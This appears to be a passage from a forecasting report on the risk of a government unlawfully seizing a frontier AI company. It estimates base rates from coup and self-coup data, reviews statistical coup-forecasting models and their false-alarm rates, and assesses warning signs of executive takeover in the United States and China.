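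The number then rose again. About one coup a year succeeded in the decade before 2021, Noon Post reports from the same data, but five succeeded in 2021, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. Powell and Thyne told Index on Censorship that eight of Africa's 13 coup attempts from 2021 to 2023 succeeded. In *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, Yekple and Mitkov (2026) put the number of African coups from 2020 to 2025 at eleven. The last two, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, came within weeks of each other, and soldiers in Benin attempted a coup soon afterwards but failed, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025).

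On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls this an apparent attempt to seize power. The government called it a mutiny, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Angriffe im Niger* (2026), although it also accused the rebels of attacking the presidential palace. Powell and Thyne tentatively recorded a coup attempt the same day and warned that substantial revisions to their data would follow within weeks. Any coup rate that includes 2026 is therefore provisional.

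The recent coups should barely change a forecast for the United States or China, because they are concentrated in a group of poor countries with young populations, several of them already under military rule.

### Self-coups and incumbent takeovers

John Chin and Joseph Wright, two of Colpus's creators, recorded 46 attempted self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. A sitting leader already commands the army and the civil service, and most failures happen when soldiers and party colleagues defect. Chin and Wright published these figures in Asia Times after South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and had to lift it within hours. Eighteen members of his own party had joined the vote to end it.

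A third of the 46 attempts took place in the most recent decade. The rate more than tripled, from about 0.4 attempts a year before then to 1.5, but there are also many more democracies than there used to be. If there were 100 democracies on average in the last decade and 60 on average over the whole 80 years (illustrative round numbers), the rate per democracy nearly doubled, from 0.8% a year to 1.5%.

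Colpus's definition requires an illegal act, so Chin and Wright leave out Bolivia's President Evo Morales, who got around his term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval. Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup use a broader category, the incumbent takeover, in which a leader substantially weakens the formal or informal limits on the office. Their dataset has 279 cases between 1913 and 2019. Many of these are executive aggrandizement in the sense used earlier, so their rate is a poor guide to the rate of unlawful seizures, but a better guide to the conditions that might precede them.

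Forecasters should treat democracies and autocracies separately. The figure of 46 covers only elected leaders, and a low count of self-coups in an autocracy would not be reassuring, because a leader who has already subdued the courts and parliament has no power left to seize from them. Such a leader could direct an AI company without doing anything that a self-coup dataset would record.

The United States has one disputed case. Chin and Wright count President Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election as an attempted self-coup. The Cline Center appears to agree, since its log lists a self-coup whose reference number combines the American country code with the date 6 January 2021. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes self-coups, so these events count as one American attempt or none, depending on the dataset.

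### Expropriation and the price of oil

Governments have taken over companies far more often than leaders have carried out self-coups. Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations of foreign-owned firms in developing countries and found that they peaked in the mid-1970s. Christopher Hajzler found far fewer from 1993 to 2006, a large share of them in oil and mining.

These counts of expropriations are hard to convert into a rate for AI companies. One expropriation may cover every foreign firm in an industry, and calculating a rate also requires knowing how many firms governments could have taken but didn't. The expropriated firms were foreign-owned, while the leading American AI companies are in their home country, where their owners can vote, lobby and sue. The counts also mix lawful takings with unlawful ones.

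The research on oil is more useful for explaining when governments are tempted to nationalise. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that oil nationalisations from 1960 to 2006 were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time. In their model, the government knows that it will run the oilfields less efficiently than the company did, so it gains from taking them only when prices are high enough for the profits to outweigh the lost efficiency. It then takes the fields unless courts or other institutions deter it.

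The temptation also applies to an AI company whose value rises each year, since there is more to take. The rest of the mechanism fits less well, because an AI company's researchers can resign, whereas an oilfield stays where it is and a government can hire contractors to pump it. Existing model weights are more like an oilfield because they still work after the staff leave, but they lose value as rivals release better ones.

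Institutions also matter, because governments with strong courts can take a share of a company's profits without seizing it. Britain introduced a special tax on North Sea oil profits in 1975. By that precedent, an American forecaster should expect taxes, government shareholdings and tougher contracts well before an unlawful seizure as a company's valuation rises. If the government mainly wants control over what the models do, a tax is no substitute for seizure, and the study of oil is of little use.

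### Estimating from no events

Rich democracies present a different difficulty, because successful coups there are so rare that the count may be zero. From 1976 to 2025, no coup removed a leader in the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand or 15 Western European countries, a total of 1,000 country-years. The observed rate is 0%, but a forecast should be higher, because an event can be possible and still not occur in a sample of this size.

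When no coups have been observed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on their yearly chance. If the true yearly chance is *p*, the chance of seeing no coups in *n* country-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With *n* = 1,000, the bound is 0.3% a year. At any higher rate, the chance of 1,000 country-years without a coup would have been less than 5%.

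For a single best estimate, forecasters can use the Jeffreys method, which adds half an event and half a non-event to the record. With *x* events in *n* country-years, the estimate is (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). Here that gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05% a year, one-sixth of the upper bound. Laplace's method adds one of each instead, which would double the estimate. With no recorded events, the choice of method affects the estimate as much as a real observation would.

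Both calculations treat every country-year as separate evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. If the same alliances and prosperity protected all 20 countries, each country's history adds little to what the others show. In the extreme case, the record is equivalent to observing one country for 50 years, and the upper bound rises to about 6%.

The base rate also depends on when the reference class starts. In May 1958 the French army in Algiers revolted, and the crisis brought Charles de Gaulle to power, but parliament voted him in. Forecasters using a class that starts in 1950 would have to decide whether that was a successful coup, and would also have to count the failed revolt by French generals in 1961 as an attempt.

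The AI companies' own record is too short to distinguish a seizure rate of 4% a year from one of 0.04%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had roughly 12 company-years between them from 2023 to 2025, without a known seizure. That gives an exact upper bound of about 22% a year for each company. The Jeffreys estimate is almost 4%, but it mostly reflects the half-event that the method adds. The record might also be missing a covert seizure.

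### How far the answer moves

For all countries from 1960 to 2016, Predictive Heuristics reports 414 coup attempts and 206 successes in about 9,500 country-years. Its breakdown of the missing data adds up to 445 attempts, which would raise the yearly rate of attempts from 4.4% to 4.7%. Changing the reference class changes the rate far more. The last column below converts each yearly rate into the chance of at least one event in three years, the length of the model question's window.

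| Reference class | Record | Rate per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts, all countries, 1960–2016 | 414 in about 9,500 country-years | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| Successful coups, all countries, 1960–2016 | 206 in about 9,500 | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| Successful coups, all countries, decade before 2021 | About 10 in 1,950 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Successful self-coups by elected leaders, 1945–2024 | About 37 in 4,800 (assuming 60 democracies) | 0.8% | 2.3% |
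| Attempted self-coups, 20 rich democracies, 1976–2025 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% (Jeffreys) | 0.45% |
| Successful coups, 20 rich democracies, 1976–2025 | 0 in 1,000 | 0.05% (Jeffreys); at most 0.3% | 0.15%; at most 0.9% |
| Unlawful presidential seizure of a major US industry, 1946–2025 | 1 in 80 years | 1.9% (Jeffreys) | 5.5% |

The highest three-year figure is more than 80 times the lowest. Even for successful coups alone, the figures for all countries and for rich democracies differ by a factor of about 40, and more careful arithmetic will not close that gap.

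The last row rests on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, which the Supreme Court struck down. This is the closest match in the table because the country, the kind of target and the kind of illegality all fit. But the class was built around this one famous case, which inflates the rate. Choosing countries because they had a known attempt would inflate the self-coup rate in the same way. Adding South Korea, a democracy since 1988, to the 20 rich democracies would add 38 country-years and Yoon's attempt, raising the Jeffreys estimate from 0.15% to 0.24%. But anyone who adds South Korea should also add Taiwan and every other democracy that became rich in the same period, most of which had no such attempt. It is safer to write down the criteria for membership before looking at which countries had events.

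Those criteria should be features that plausibly affect the risk. Cincotta found that countries with a median age of 25.5 or below were disproportionately likely to have successful coups, while the median age in both the United States and China is close to 40. Wealth and a long democratic history also suggest a lower risk for the United States, so the all-country rates are too high for it. The rich-democracy rates are a better starting point, though the steel case is a reason not to use the very lowest. A starting range of roughly 0.05% to 2% a year is defensible. The range is wide because the evidence is weak, and statistical models that use the same coup data can narrow it only for coups.

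These rates need a further adjustment because they are for related events. If a self-coup has a 0.15% chance of happening in a year, and a leader who attempted one would have a 30% chance of also taking over an AI company, that path contributes 0.045% a year. A forecaster then has to add the chance of a seizure without a self-coup, which could easily be larger because a president who wants to control a company may not need to close Congress.

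### Whether AI breaks the comparison

The most serious objection to all these figures is that they come from a world in which plotters needed accomplices. If AI systems could replace those accomplices, as Forethought fears, a thousand country-years without a seizure of power in rich democracies would be very weak evidence about the future risk.

About half of ordinary coup attempts already succeed, so if the number of attempts stayed the same, even an AI that guaranteed success would only about double the rate of successful coups. More than four in five self-coup attempts already succeed, so the increase there would be less than a quarter. To raise either rate tenfold, AI would have to lead people to attempt far more coups.

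Attempts to seize power are rare in rich democracies partly because anyone tempted to try expects to fail and go to prison. If AI changed that expectation, attempts could multiply, and the historical rate doesn't limit how common they could become. The low rate has other causes that AI would take longer to change. Most leaders don't want to overthrow their constitution, and those who do have rivals with their own AI systems. The main disagreement is over how much of the low rate came from deterrence and how much from a lack of motive. Coup datasets cannot settle this because they record only the people who tried.

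Technology has probably shifted coup rates before. Predictive Heuristics notes that attempts became less common as mobile phones and the internet spread, and suggests that plotters found it harder to control the news and convince people they had won. During the 2016 attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan first addressed the public by video call on a mobile phone. The end of the Cold War could instead explain the decline, but whatever the cause, the rate changed several-fold within a few decades. A forecaster who multiplies a base rate by three or five to allow for AI is therefore within the range of past experience, but would need evidence from outside the historical record to justify multiplying it by 100.

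The multiplier should also depend on the date. Plotters can do without accomplices only once AI can do their work, so historical rates should get more weight in forecasts for 2027 than for 2035.

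## Statistical models that forecast coups across countries

A statistical model compares a country's recent features with those of countries that went on to have coups, and so gives each country its own probability instead of the single base rate for its class. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded two of the best-known models, and staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built another. All of them forecast trouble for governments, and none has a variable for AI. At most, they could help a forecaster place a particular country within the base rates' range of 0.05% to 2% a year.

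### From a table of countries to a ranked list

A modeller starts with a table that has one row for each country in each year or month. One column records the outcome, with 1 for a coup and 0 for none. The other columns hold possible predictors, such as income per person, infant mortality, the type of government and the number of recent coups. The modeller pairs each outcome with predictors from an earlier period, because a forecaster will have only past data.

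The next step is to estimate how the predictors relate to the outcome. A standard method is logistic regression, which uses the formula

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of a coup, each *x* is a predictor, and *a* and each *b* are the numbers that best fit the past data. Raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of a coup by *e* to the power *b*₁, the odds ratio. If *b*₁ is 0.69, the odds double, and a 1% probability rises to just under 2%.

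A random forest needs no such formula. It consists of many decision trees, each of which splits a random sample of the rows with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below a certain level. The forecast combines the results of all the trees. This method can pick up combinations of conditions that the modeller did not specify.

The modeller then tests the estimates on later years that were not used to fit the model. To make a forecast, the modeller enters each country's latest figures and ranks the countries by their estimated probability of a coup. For its 2020 forecasts, Predictive Heuristics trained random forests on data from 1960 to 2018, using Powell and Thyne's list of coups, and then used 2019 figures to estimate the risk in 2020.

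The data always have gaps. For its 2017 forecasts, Predictive Heuristics lost about 30% of the country-years and 30% of the coup attempts to missing data. Many of the lost rows covered newly independent former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, where one would expect coups. The forecasts also left out the size and structure of the armed forces because those data were too incomplete. Forecasters would want to know about infighting among officers, but it is hard to measure.

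### The Task Force model

The CIA funds the Political Instability Task Force, a research group whose best-known model appeared in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues. They tried to identify countries two years before serious trouble began. Their definition of trouble covered civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", which were mostly sharp turns from democracy towards authoritarian rule. After merging events that overlapped or happened in quick succession, they had 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. Episodes began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years.

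In one respect, this definition suits the subject of this report better than a coup dataset does. It counts both self-coups that destroy a democracy and military coups against one as adverse regime changes, but often excludes cases where one general overthrows another. France's 1958 crisis, which is hard to classify as a coup, is listed as a regime change.

Because onsets of instability are rare, Goldstone and colleagues used the case-control method that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. They matched each onset with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that stayed stable around the same time. Without this matching, a model could appear accurate merely by separating Africa from Europe. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, they picked three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four using data from 1967. The method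 gave them 117 usable onsets and 351 controls.

They tried many predictors and kept four:

| Predictor | Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 36.9 |
| | Partial autocracy, against full autocracy | 6.4 |
| | Partial democracy without factionalism, against full autocracy | 6.2 |
| | Full democracy, against full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
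| Infant mortality | A country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 |
| Conflict nearby | Armed conflict in four or more bordering states, against fewer | 22.0 |
| Discrimination | State-led discrimination against a minority, against none | 1.9 |

Factionalism here means sharply polarised, uncompromising competition between blocs that pursue narrow interests, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup. Adding inflation, recession, ethnic diversity or oil exports to these four predictors did not improve the model, and neural networks did not forecast substantially better than the simple regression.

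The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders judge factionalism partly by low-level political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type hardly changed.

The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls. But only about 60% of its alarms were correct, even in the matched sample, where one row in four was an onset.

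A more realistic test covered almost every country from 1995 to 2004. For each year, Goldstone and colleagues estimated the model using only earlier data and flagged the fifth of countries with the highest scores. They caught 18 of the 21 onsets but also flagged 233 country-years in which no onset followed, so only 7% of the alarms were true. The model was about as accurate as before, but most alarms were false because onsets were much rarer than in the matched sample.

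### Forecasting by the month

Yearly data can show which countries are fragile but give little idea of when a crisis will come. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) addressed timing with monthly data for up to 168 countries. An irregular leadership change is one that breaks a country's own rules or conventions. The dataset has 45 cases from March 2001 to March 2014, of which about 35% were classic military coups and 38% followed mass protests. The cases include both the 2012 coup in Mali and the resignation of Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, during protests that year.

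Their method, split-population duration regression, uses two equations. The first estimates whether a country is at risk at all, mainly from slow-moving features such as wealth. The second estimates how soon a change will come if it is, from factors that vary monthly, such as protests and quarrels inside the government. The monthly figures came largely from a computerised record of events in news reports.

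Beger and colleagues built seven such models, each on a different theme, and combined them, weighting each by how well it had predicted and how much it added to the others. A model of contagion, which used political terror at home and resistance and repression in nearby countries, received 68% of the weight. A model of internal conflict received 29%. The other five, including a loose adaptation of the Task Force model, shared the remaining 3%.

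They turned monthly probabilities into a six-month forecast by multiplying together the chances of each month passing without the forecast event, then subtracting the result from 1. A steady 1% a month, for example, gives 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. For April to September 2014, they gave Ukraine 28%, Bosnia and Herzegovina 19%, Yemen 10%, Egypt 7% and Thailand 6%.

Beger and colleagues delivered the forecast on 8 May, a day after Thailand's constitutional court removed the prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra. The army seized power on 22 May. Ranking Thailand fifth in the world from March data was a success, although anyone following Thai politics would also have been worried by then. We can't tell from one case whether 6% was the right probability. The probabilities for the 20 highest-ranked countries add up to about 1.2, so they expected about one irregular change among those countries in six months,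 with little confidence about where.

### CoupCast and the IMF model

CoupCast was meant to keep such forecasts up to date. Curtis Bell developed it at the foundation One Earth Future, where his successors published monthly updates. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell, co-creator of the Powell and Thyne dataset, now directs it from the University of Kentucky. Its original estimates end in August 2021, just before soldiers took power in Guinea, and its team planned a relaunch for spring 2025. A forecaster who wants regular estimates should therefore have a fallback, such as the Predictive Heuristics model, which others can rerun with newer data because its code was published under an open licence.

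The IMF study came after the surge of African coups that began in 2020. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in *Political Fragility*, used 55 predictors for 192 countries and trained their model on the years 1970 to 2019, which contained 293 coups and coup attempts. They tried random forests and a related method that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and kept whichever predicted better. They then forecast coups for 2020 to 2022. Of the ten countries that had coups in those years, all but Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest forecast risk.

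Cebotari and colleagues also calculated how much each predictor had raised or lowered a country's forecast. Niger and Gabon both had coups in the summer of 2023, and weak growth, young populations and recent coups had raised the forecasts for both. In Niger, conflict and instability mattered most, along with coups in neighbouring countries. In Gabon, inequality, weak democracy and poor governance mattered more.

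Cebotari and colleagues acknowledge that the model is better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when their crises will happen. They omit results for high-risk countries that had no coup because such forecasts are politically sensitive. An international body would presumably be even more reluctant to publish a forecast for the United States or China.

### Why a good ranking still produces false alarms

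Modellers usually report accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC). This is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country-year with a coup than to a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The curve plots the share of coups correctly flagged against the share of country-years without coups wrongly flagged, as the threshold for raising an alarm falls.

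AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, better reflects what the user of a warning cares about. Recall is the share of coups that the model predicts, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of country-years that had a coup, which can be tiny.

Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, who made the 2020 forecasts for Predictive Heuristics, also tested their method on 2010 to 2019. The test data included 18 country-years with attempted coups, 1.2% of the total. The AUC-ROC was 0.810, so the model ranked a country-year with an attempt above one without about four times out of five. The AUC-PR was only 0.047, which is about four times better than guessing but means that roughly 95% of alarms were false, averaged over different thresholds.

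Both figures can be right because quiet years vastly outnumber coups. Suppose a model catches 80% of coups (its sensitivity, another word for recall) and correctly leaves 80% of quiet years unflagged (its specificity). In 10,000 country-years, the alarms would look like this:

| | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years with a coup | 100 | 10 |
| Coups flagged | 80 | 8 |
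| Quiet years flagged | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3.9% | 0.4% |

An alarm here has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%), and the absence of an alarm lowers a 1% probability of a coup to about 0.25%. For half the alarms to be true at a base rate of 1%, a model that catches 80% of coups could wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of quiet years. At a base rate of 0.1%, the limit would be 0.08%, and none of these models comes close to that.

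Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is a misleading way to judge these forecasts because it rewards never raising an alarm. When Beger and colleagues raised an alarm for every country-month with a forecast above 0.43%, they caught 22 of 44 leadership changes and raised 2,199 false alarms. By those counts, they classified 91.4% of country-months correctly. Someone who never raised an alarm would have classified 99.8% correctly but missed all 44 leadership changes.

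The results also depend on how long a period each alarm covers. With a higher threshold of 1.6%, Beger and colleagues caught only four changes and raised 77 false alarms, so 5% of the alarms were true. But 38 of the false alarms came within six months of a real change. Counting those as successes raises the share to 52%.

| Model and rule for raising an alarm | Events caught | True alarms | True alarms if guessing |
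|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone and colleagues: top fifth of countries, 1995–2004 | 18 of 21 | 7% | 1.7% |
| Beger and colleagues: country-months above 0.43%, 2001–2014 | 22 of 44 | 1% | 0.17% |
| Beger and colleagues: country-months above 1.6%, 2001–2014 | 4 of 44 | 5% | 0.17% |
| Cebotari and colleagues: top 25 countries, 2020–2022 | 9 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The IMF model has the highest share of true alarms partly because each alarm covers three years, and coups were unusually common in those years. The monthly results include data that Beger and colleagues used to fit their model, which makes its performance look better than it is. In months held back for testing, the model's AUC-ROC was 0.839, but only eight country-months in that period had a leadership change, so one or two surprises could have shifted the score noticeably. The IMF model's AUC-ROC was 0.878.

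"False alarm" is also a slightly unfair term, because ranking a country near the top of the list is not a prediction that a coup will happen there. A modeller who gives a country a 4% chance of a coup expects no coup 24 times out of 25.

### How the Task Force model lost accuracy

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the Task Force model on periods other than 1995 to 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. They found that its predictive power varied substantially. The model performed best in that original decade and relatively poorly in more recent years.

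Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began at the end of 2010 did not fully explain the decline in the model's accuracy, even though the uprisings struck autocracies, which the model treats as relatively safe. They also found similar problems in a model of armed conflict and in a model of nonviolent uprisings that Erica Chenoweth, a co-author of the paper, had helped build. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

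Forecasting with a regression requires assuming that the relationships estimated from past data will hold in the future. If polarisation becomes more dangerous in established democracies, or poverty less dangerous in autocracies, forecasts based on the old odds ratios will be misleading even if every input is correct. Even a modest loss of accuracy can make an alarm much less informative. In a hypothetical case where sensitivity and specificity both fall from 80% to 65%, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.9, and an alarm then raises a 1% probability to 1.8% instead of 3.9%.

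Modellers can re-estimate a model as new data arrive, and the IMF results suggest that a newer model can still rank countries well. However, those results cover just three years and ten countries with coups, nearly all of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Goldstone and colleagues tested their model over a longer period and on more events, and its performance still declined.

### The United States, China and Britain

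For 2017, Predictive Heuristics gave the United States a 2% chance of a coup attempt, ranking it 103rd of 161 countries. That was a much higher risk than for almost all other developed democracies. Part of the reason was infant mortality, which is higher in the United States than in other wealthy democracies. Infant mortality is a reasonable proxy for poverty and weak government across the world, but the gap between the United States and Britain is only one or two deaths per 1,000 births, and has no plausible bearing on whether generals obey the president.

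The 2% figure is also too high to take literally. If it were right for rich democracies in general, the 1,000 country-years used for the base rates would contain about 20 coup attempts. The real number is far lower, and Spain's failed coup of February 1981 is one of the few examples. A model can have a high AUC-ROC and still overestimate the risk in the safest countries, because AUC-ROC measures only how well the model ranks cases by risk.

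The ranking may mean little among the safest countries. A model could put half the world's countries at the bottom because they are rich and stable, and rank the rest at random. If the bottom half never had coups, a country that had one would rank above a randomly chosen country without one every time the latter was in the bottom half, and half the time otherwise. The AUC-ROC would be 0.75, even though the model could not tell which of two fragile countries was at greater risk, or whether the United States was at greater risk than Denmark.

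The Task Force model's inputs are even less informative for these three countries. Infant mortality is low in all of them. Only China, with 14 land neighbours, could have armed conflict in four bordering states, since the United States has two land neighbours and Britain has one. Discrimination had no significant effect on adverse regime changes, the events that most resemble an executive takeover. The remaining input is the type of government, and in 2010 Goldstone and colleagues classed every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Britain, as a full democracy.

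This model's forecast for the United States therefore depends almost entirely on how coders classify its regime. If they moved it from full democracy to partial democracy with factionalism, its odds of instability would rise about 14-fold (36.9 divided by 2.7). In the test on 1995 to 2004, the two-fifths of countries with the lowest scores had no onsets in about 500 country-years, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.1% a year. Reclassification would raise that to about 1.4%. This figure is only a rough guide, because both odds ratios have wide margins of error and the model covers civil war as well as regime change. The coding of democracy still deserves close attention, because nothing else in the model could plausibly raise the American forecast by nearly as much.

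China belongs to the Task Force's safest category, full autocracy, but Goldstone and colleagues list episodes of instability there starting in 1956, 1966 and 1988. Most of the autocracies in the coup data are much poorer and weaker states, so they provide little evidence about a rich and tightly organised ruling party. Even a perfect coup forecast for China would predict only whether its leader will be removed. The list has no episodes for the United States and one for Britain, the conflict in Northern Ireland, which has little to do with anyone taking control of a company.

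Cebotari and colleagues found that economic and political shocks barely change the probability of a coup in countries with strong institutions and high incomes. They interpret this as resilience, and they may be right. But almost no rich democracies have had coups, so a model has little data from which to learn how shocks affect them. An institution that withstands every ordinary recession might still fail under a kind of pressure it has never faced. Predictive Heuristics made a similar point about the 2017 forecast, noting that observers worried about breaks with American democratic traditions, which a model of structural features cannot easily take into account.

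Monthly news data capture public quarrels between officials, which happen even in rich countries. But a free press reports far more quarrels than a censored one, and most of them are harmless. Beger and colleagues tried to allow for this difference in reporting by including internet and mobile phone use in one of their models. Neither had a statistically significant effect, and that model received less than 1% of the weight in their combined forecast.

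For the United States and Britain, the models support a low starting probability but give no good reason to change it from year to year. Base rates for rich democracies are a better source for that probability. For China, the models give only a weak estimate of the risk of a coup, which is not the event that needs forecasting there.

Nor can any of these models supply the multiplier for AI, because they learn from the same historical record as the base rates.

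## Signs of executive takeover in the countries that host frontier labs

A US president or a Chinese party leader already commands the army, so neither needs a military coup to take control of an AI company. In both countries, it is more likely that the sitting leader, or a faction close to the leader, would move unlawfully against the judges, legislators and officials who could object. The coup models are little help in predicting such a move, so forecasters have to look for signs that one is coming.

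There is little systematic comparative research on what elected leaders do when they undermine democracy, as van Lit and van Ham point out in *The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (2025). No sign of executive takeover has an established likelihood ratio, so forecasters have to compare cases where a sign came before a self-coup with cases where the sign appeared and nothing followed.

As with the coup models, most alarms will be false. Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups worldwide from 1950 to 2022, about two a year. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Even if every self-coup happened in one of those 44 countries, each country's average chance of one would be less than 5% a year.

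### Six signs and their false alarms

Defiance of courts is the sign closest to the model question, because a leader who seizes a company unlawfully will probably be challenged in court. In April 2020, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador refused to obey Supreme Court rulings on detentions during the pandemic. A year later, his party won control of the legislature and dismissed the court's constitutional judges. But Abraham Lincoln also ignored an 1861 ruling by the chief justice on detention without trial, and he still held the 1864 election on schedule. Nord and colleagues report that the Trump administration refused to follow some court orders in 2025. It also appealed rulings it disliked, as any government might. Slow or grudging compliance is common and warrants only a small update, while open refusal to obey a final order of the highest court is much rarer and warrants a large one.

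Leaders replaced security chiefs before several self-coups. Fujimori installed a loyal army commander about four months before he closed Peru's Congress. President Trump dismissed his defence secretary in November 2020, two months before the attack on the Capitol. In September 2024, President Yoon appointed the defence minister who recommended martial law to him that December. Kim Min-seok, an opposition politician, had warned that Yoon's appointments pointed to martial law, but the government dismissed this as a conspiracy theory.

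Timing helps separate these cases from ordinary changes of staff. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, when he took office in 1981, and later rehired some of them. Trump's dismissal of inspectors at 17 or more agencies also came at the start of a term, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than the dismissal of a defence secretary after a lost election. But with fewer inspectors, outsiders are less likely to hear about later abuses, so a lack of reported abuses becomes less reassuring.

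Emergency powers are the only one of the six signs with a well-known statistical estimate. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the same ratio held for self-coups, which they did not test, an emergency would raise a 1% risk to 1.75%. The classic case is India in June 1975, when a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Within two weeks she had an emergency in force and was jailing opponents. Most emergencies are far more routine. American presidents have declared dozens since 1976, mainly to impose sanctions on foreigners. In South Korea, the emergency gave no advance warning because declaring martial law was itself the attempted self-coup, and Asia Times notes that little warning preceded it.

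Loyalty tests are weaker evidence, because every leader prefers to appoint supporters. President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in 1947, and no self-coup followed. His programme looked, however unfairly, for disloyalty to the state. Tests of personal loyalty to the leader are more worrying. In 2020, the White House personnel office questioned officials about their support for Trump, months before he tried to overturn the election. Nord and colleagues describe a broader effort in 2025 that removed people not personally loyal to him from senior posts in the Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and State departments and the FBI.

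Interference with elections often accompanies a self-coup, because many leaders attempt self-coups to stay in office. Trump pressed state officials to change the 2020 result, and Yoon sent soldiers to South Korea's election commission the night he declared martial law. But leaders who can skew an election in their favor have less need to cancel one, and interference is far more common than self-coups. Nord and colleagues found that election quality was declining in 22 countries in 2025.

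A leader's personal command of armed units matters because self-coups usually fail when soldiers refuse to take part. In April 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia claimed command of the police and other internal security forces as well as the army. Three months later he suspended parliament, and soldiers blocked its gates. Sending troops into cities is harder to interpret. In 2025, Trump sent National Guard and Marine units to cities run by Democrats, where they deterred protests. President Eisenhower also sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, but he did so to enforce a court order to desegregate a school. Forecasters can better interpret a deployment by asking whose orders the troops are carrying out and whether a court could call them back.

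Of the six signs, court defiance and emergency powers deserve the most attention in a forecast about AI companies. A president could use emergency powers to take over a data centre and then defy a court that ordered its return, without interfering in an election. Election interference mainly shows whether a leader is willing to break rules.

### From expert ratings to an index

Forecasters can use an index of democracy instead of judging each sign themselves. The best known comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks experts on each country to rate hundreds of features of its politics, such as whether the government obeys the highest court. Typically five or more experts rate each feature, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model adjusts for how strict and how reliable each expert seems to be, and combines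 their ratings into a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

The Liberal Democracy Index combines two scores between 0 and 1. The electoral score, *E*, covers elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. The liberal score, *L*, covers the limits that courts and legislators place on the executive, along with civil liberties and equality before the law. The formula is

index = 0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L*

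Because the last term multiplies the two scores, a country that does badly on either loses much of the credit for the other.

In 2025, the American index fell by 24%, and the United States dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues note that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to cause a comparable decline in Hungary. According to V-Dem, only 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

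| Score for the United States | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 |
| Electoral score (*E*) | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 |
| Limits set by the legislature | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

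An electoral score of 0.74 and an index of 0.57 imply a liberal score of about 0.74. If the electoral score had stayed at 0.84, the index would have been about 0.66, so the electoral and liberal scores each account for roughly half of the index's fall.

Lower freedom of expression caused most of the decline in the electoral score. V-Dem's experts judge features such as fraud only in election years, so the 2025 figures for those features still reflect the 2024 vote. The 2026 ratings will be the first to cover the midterms. They will describe the situation on 31 December, and if V-Dem follows its usual schedule, it will publish them in March 2027, after the model question's window has opened.

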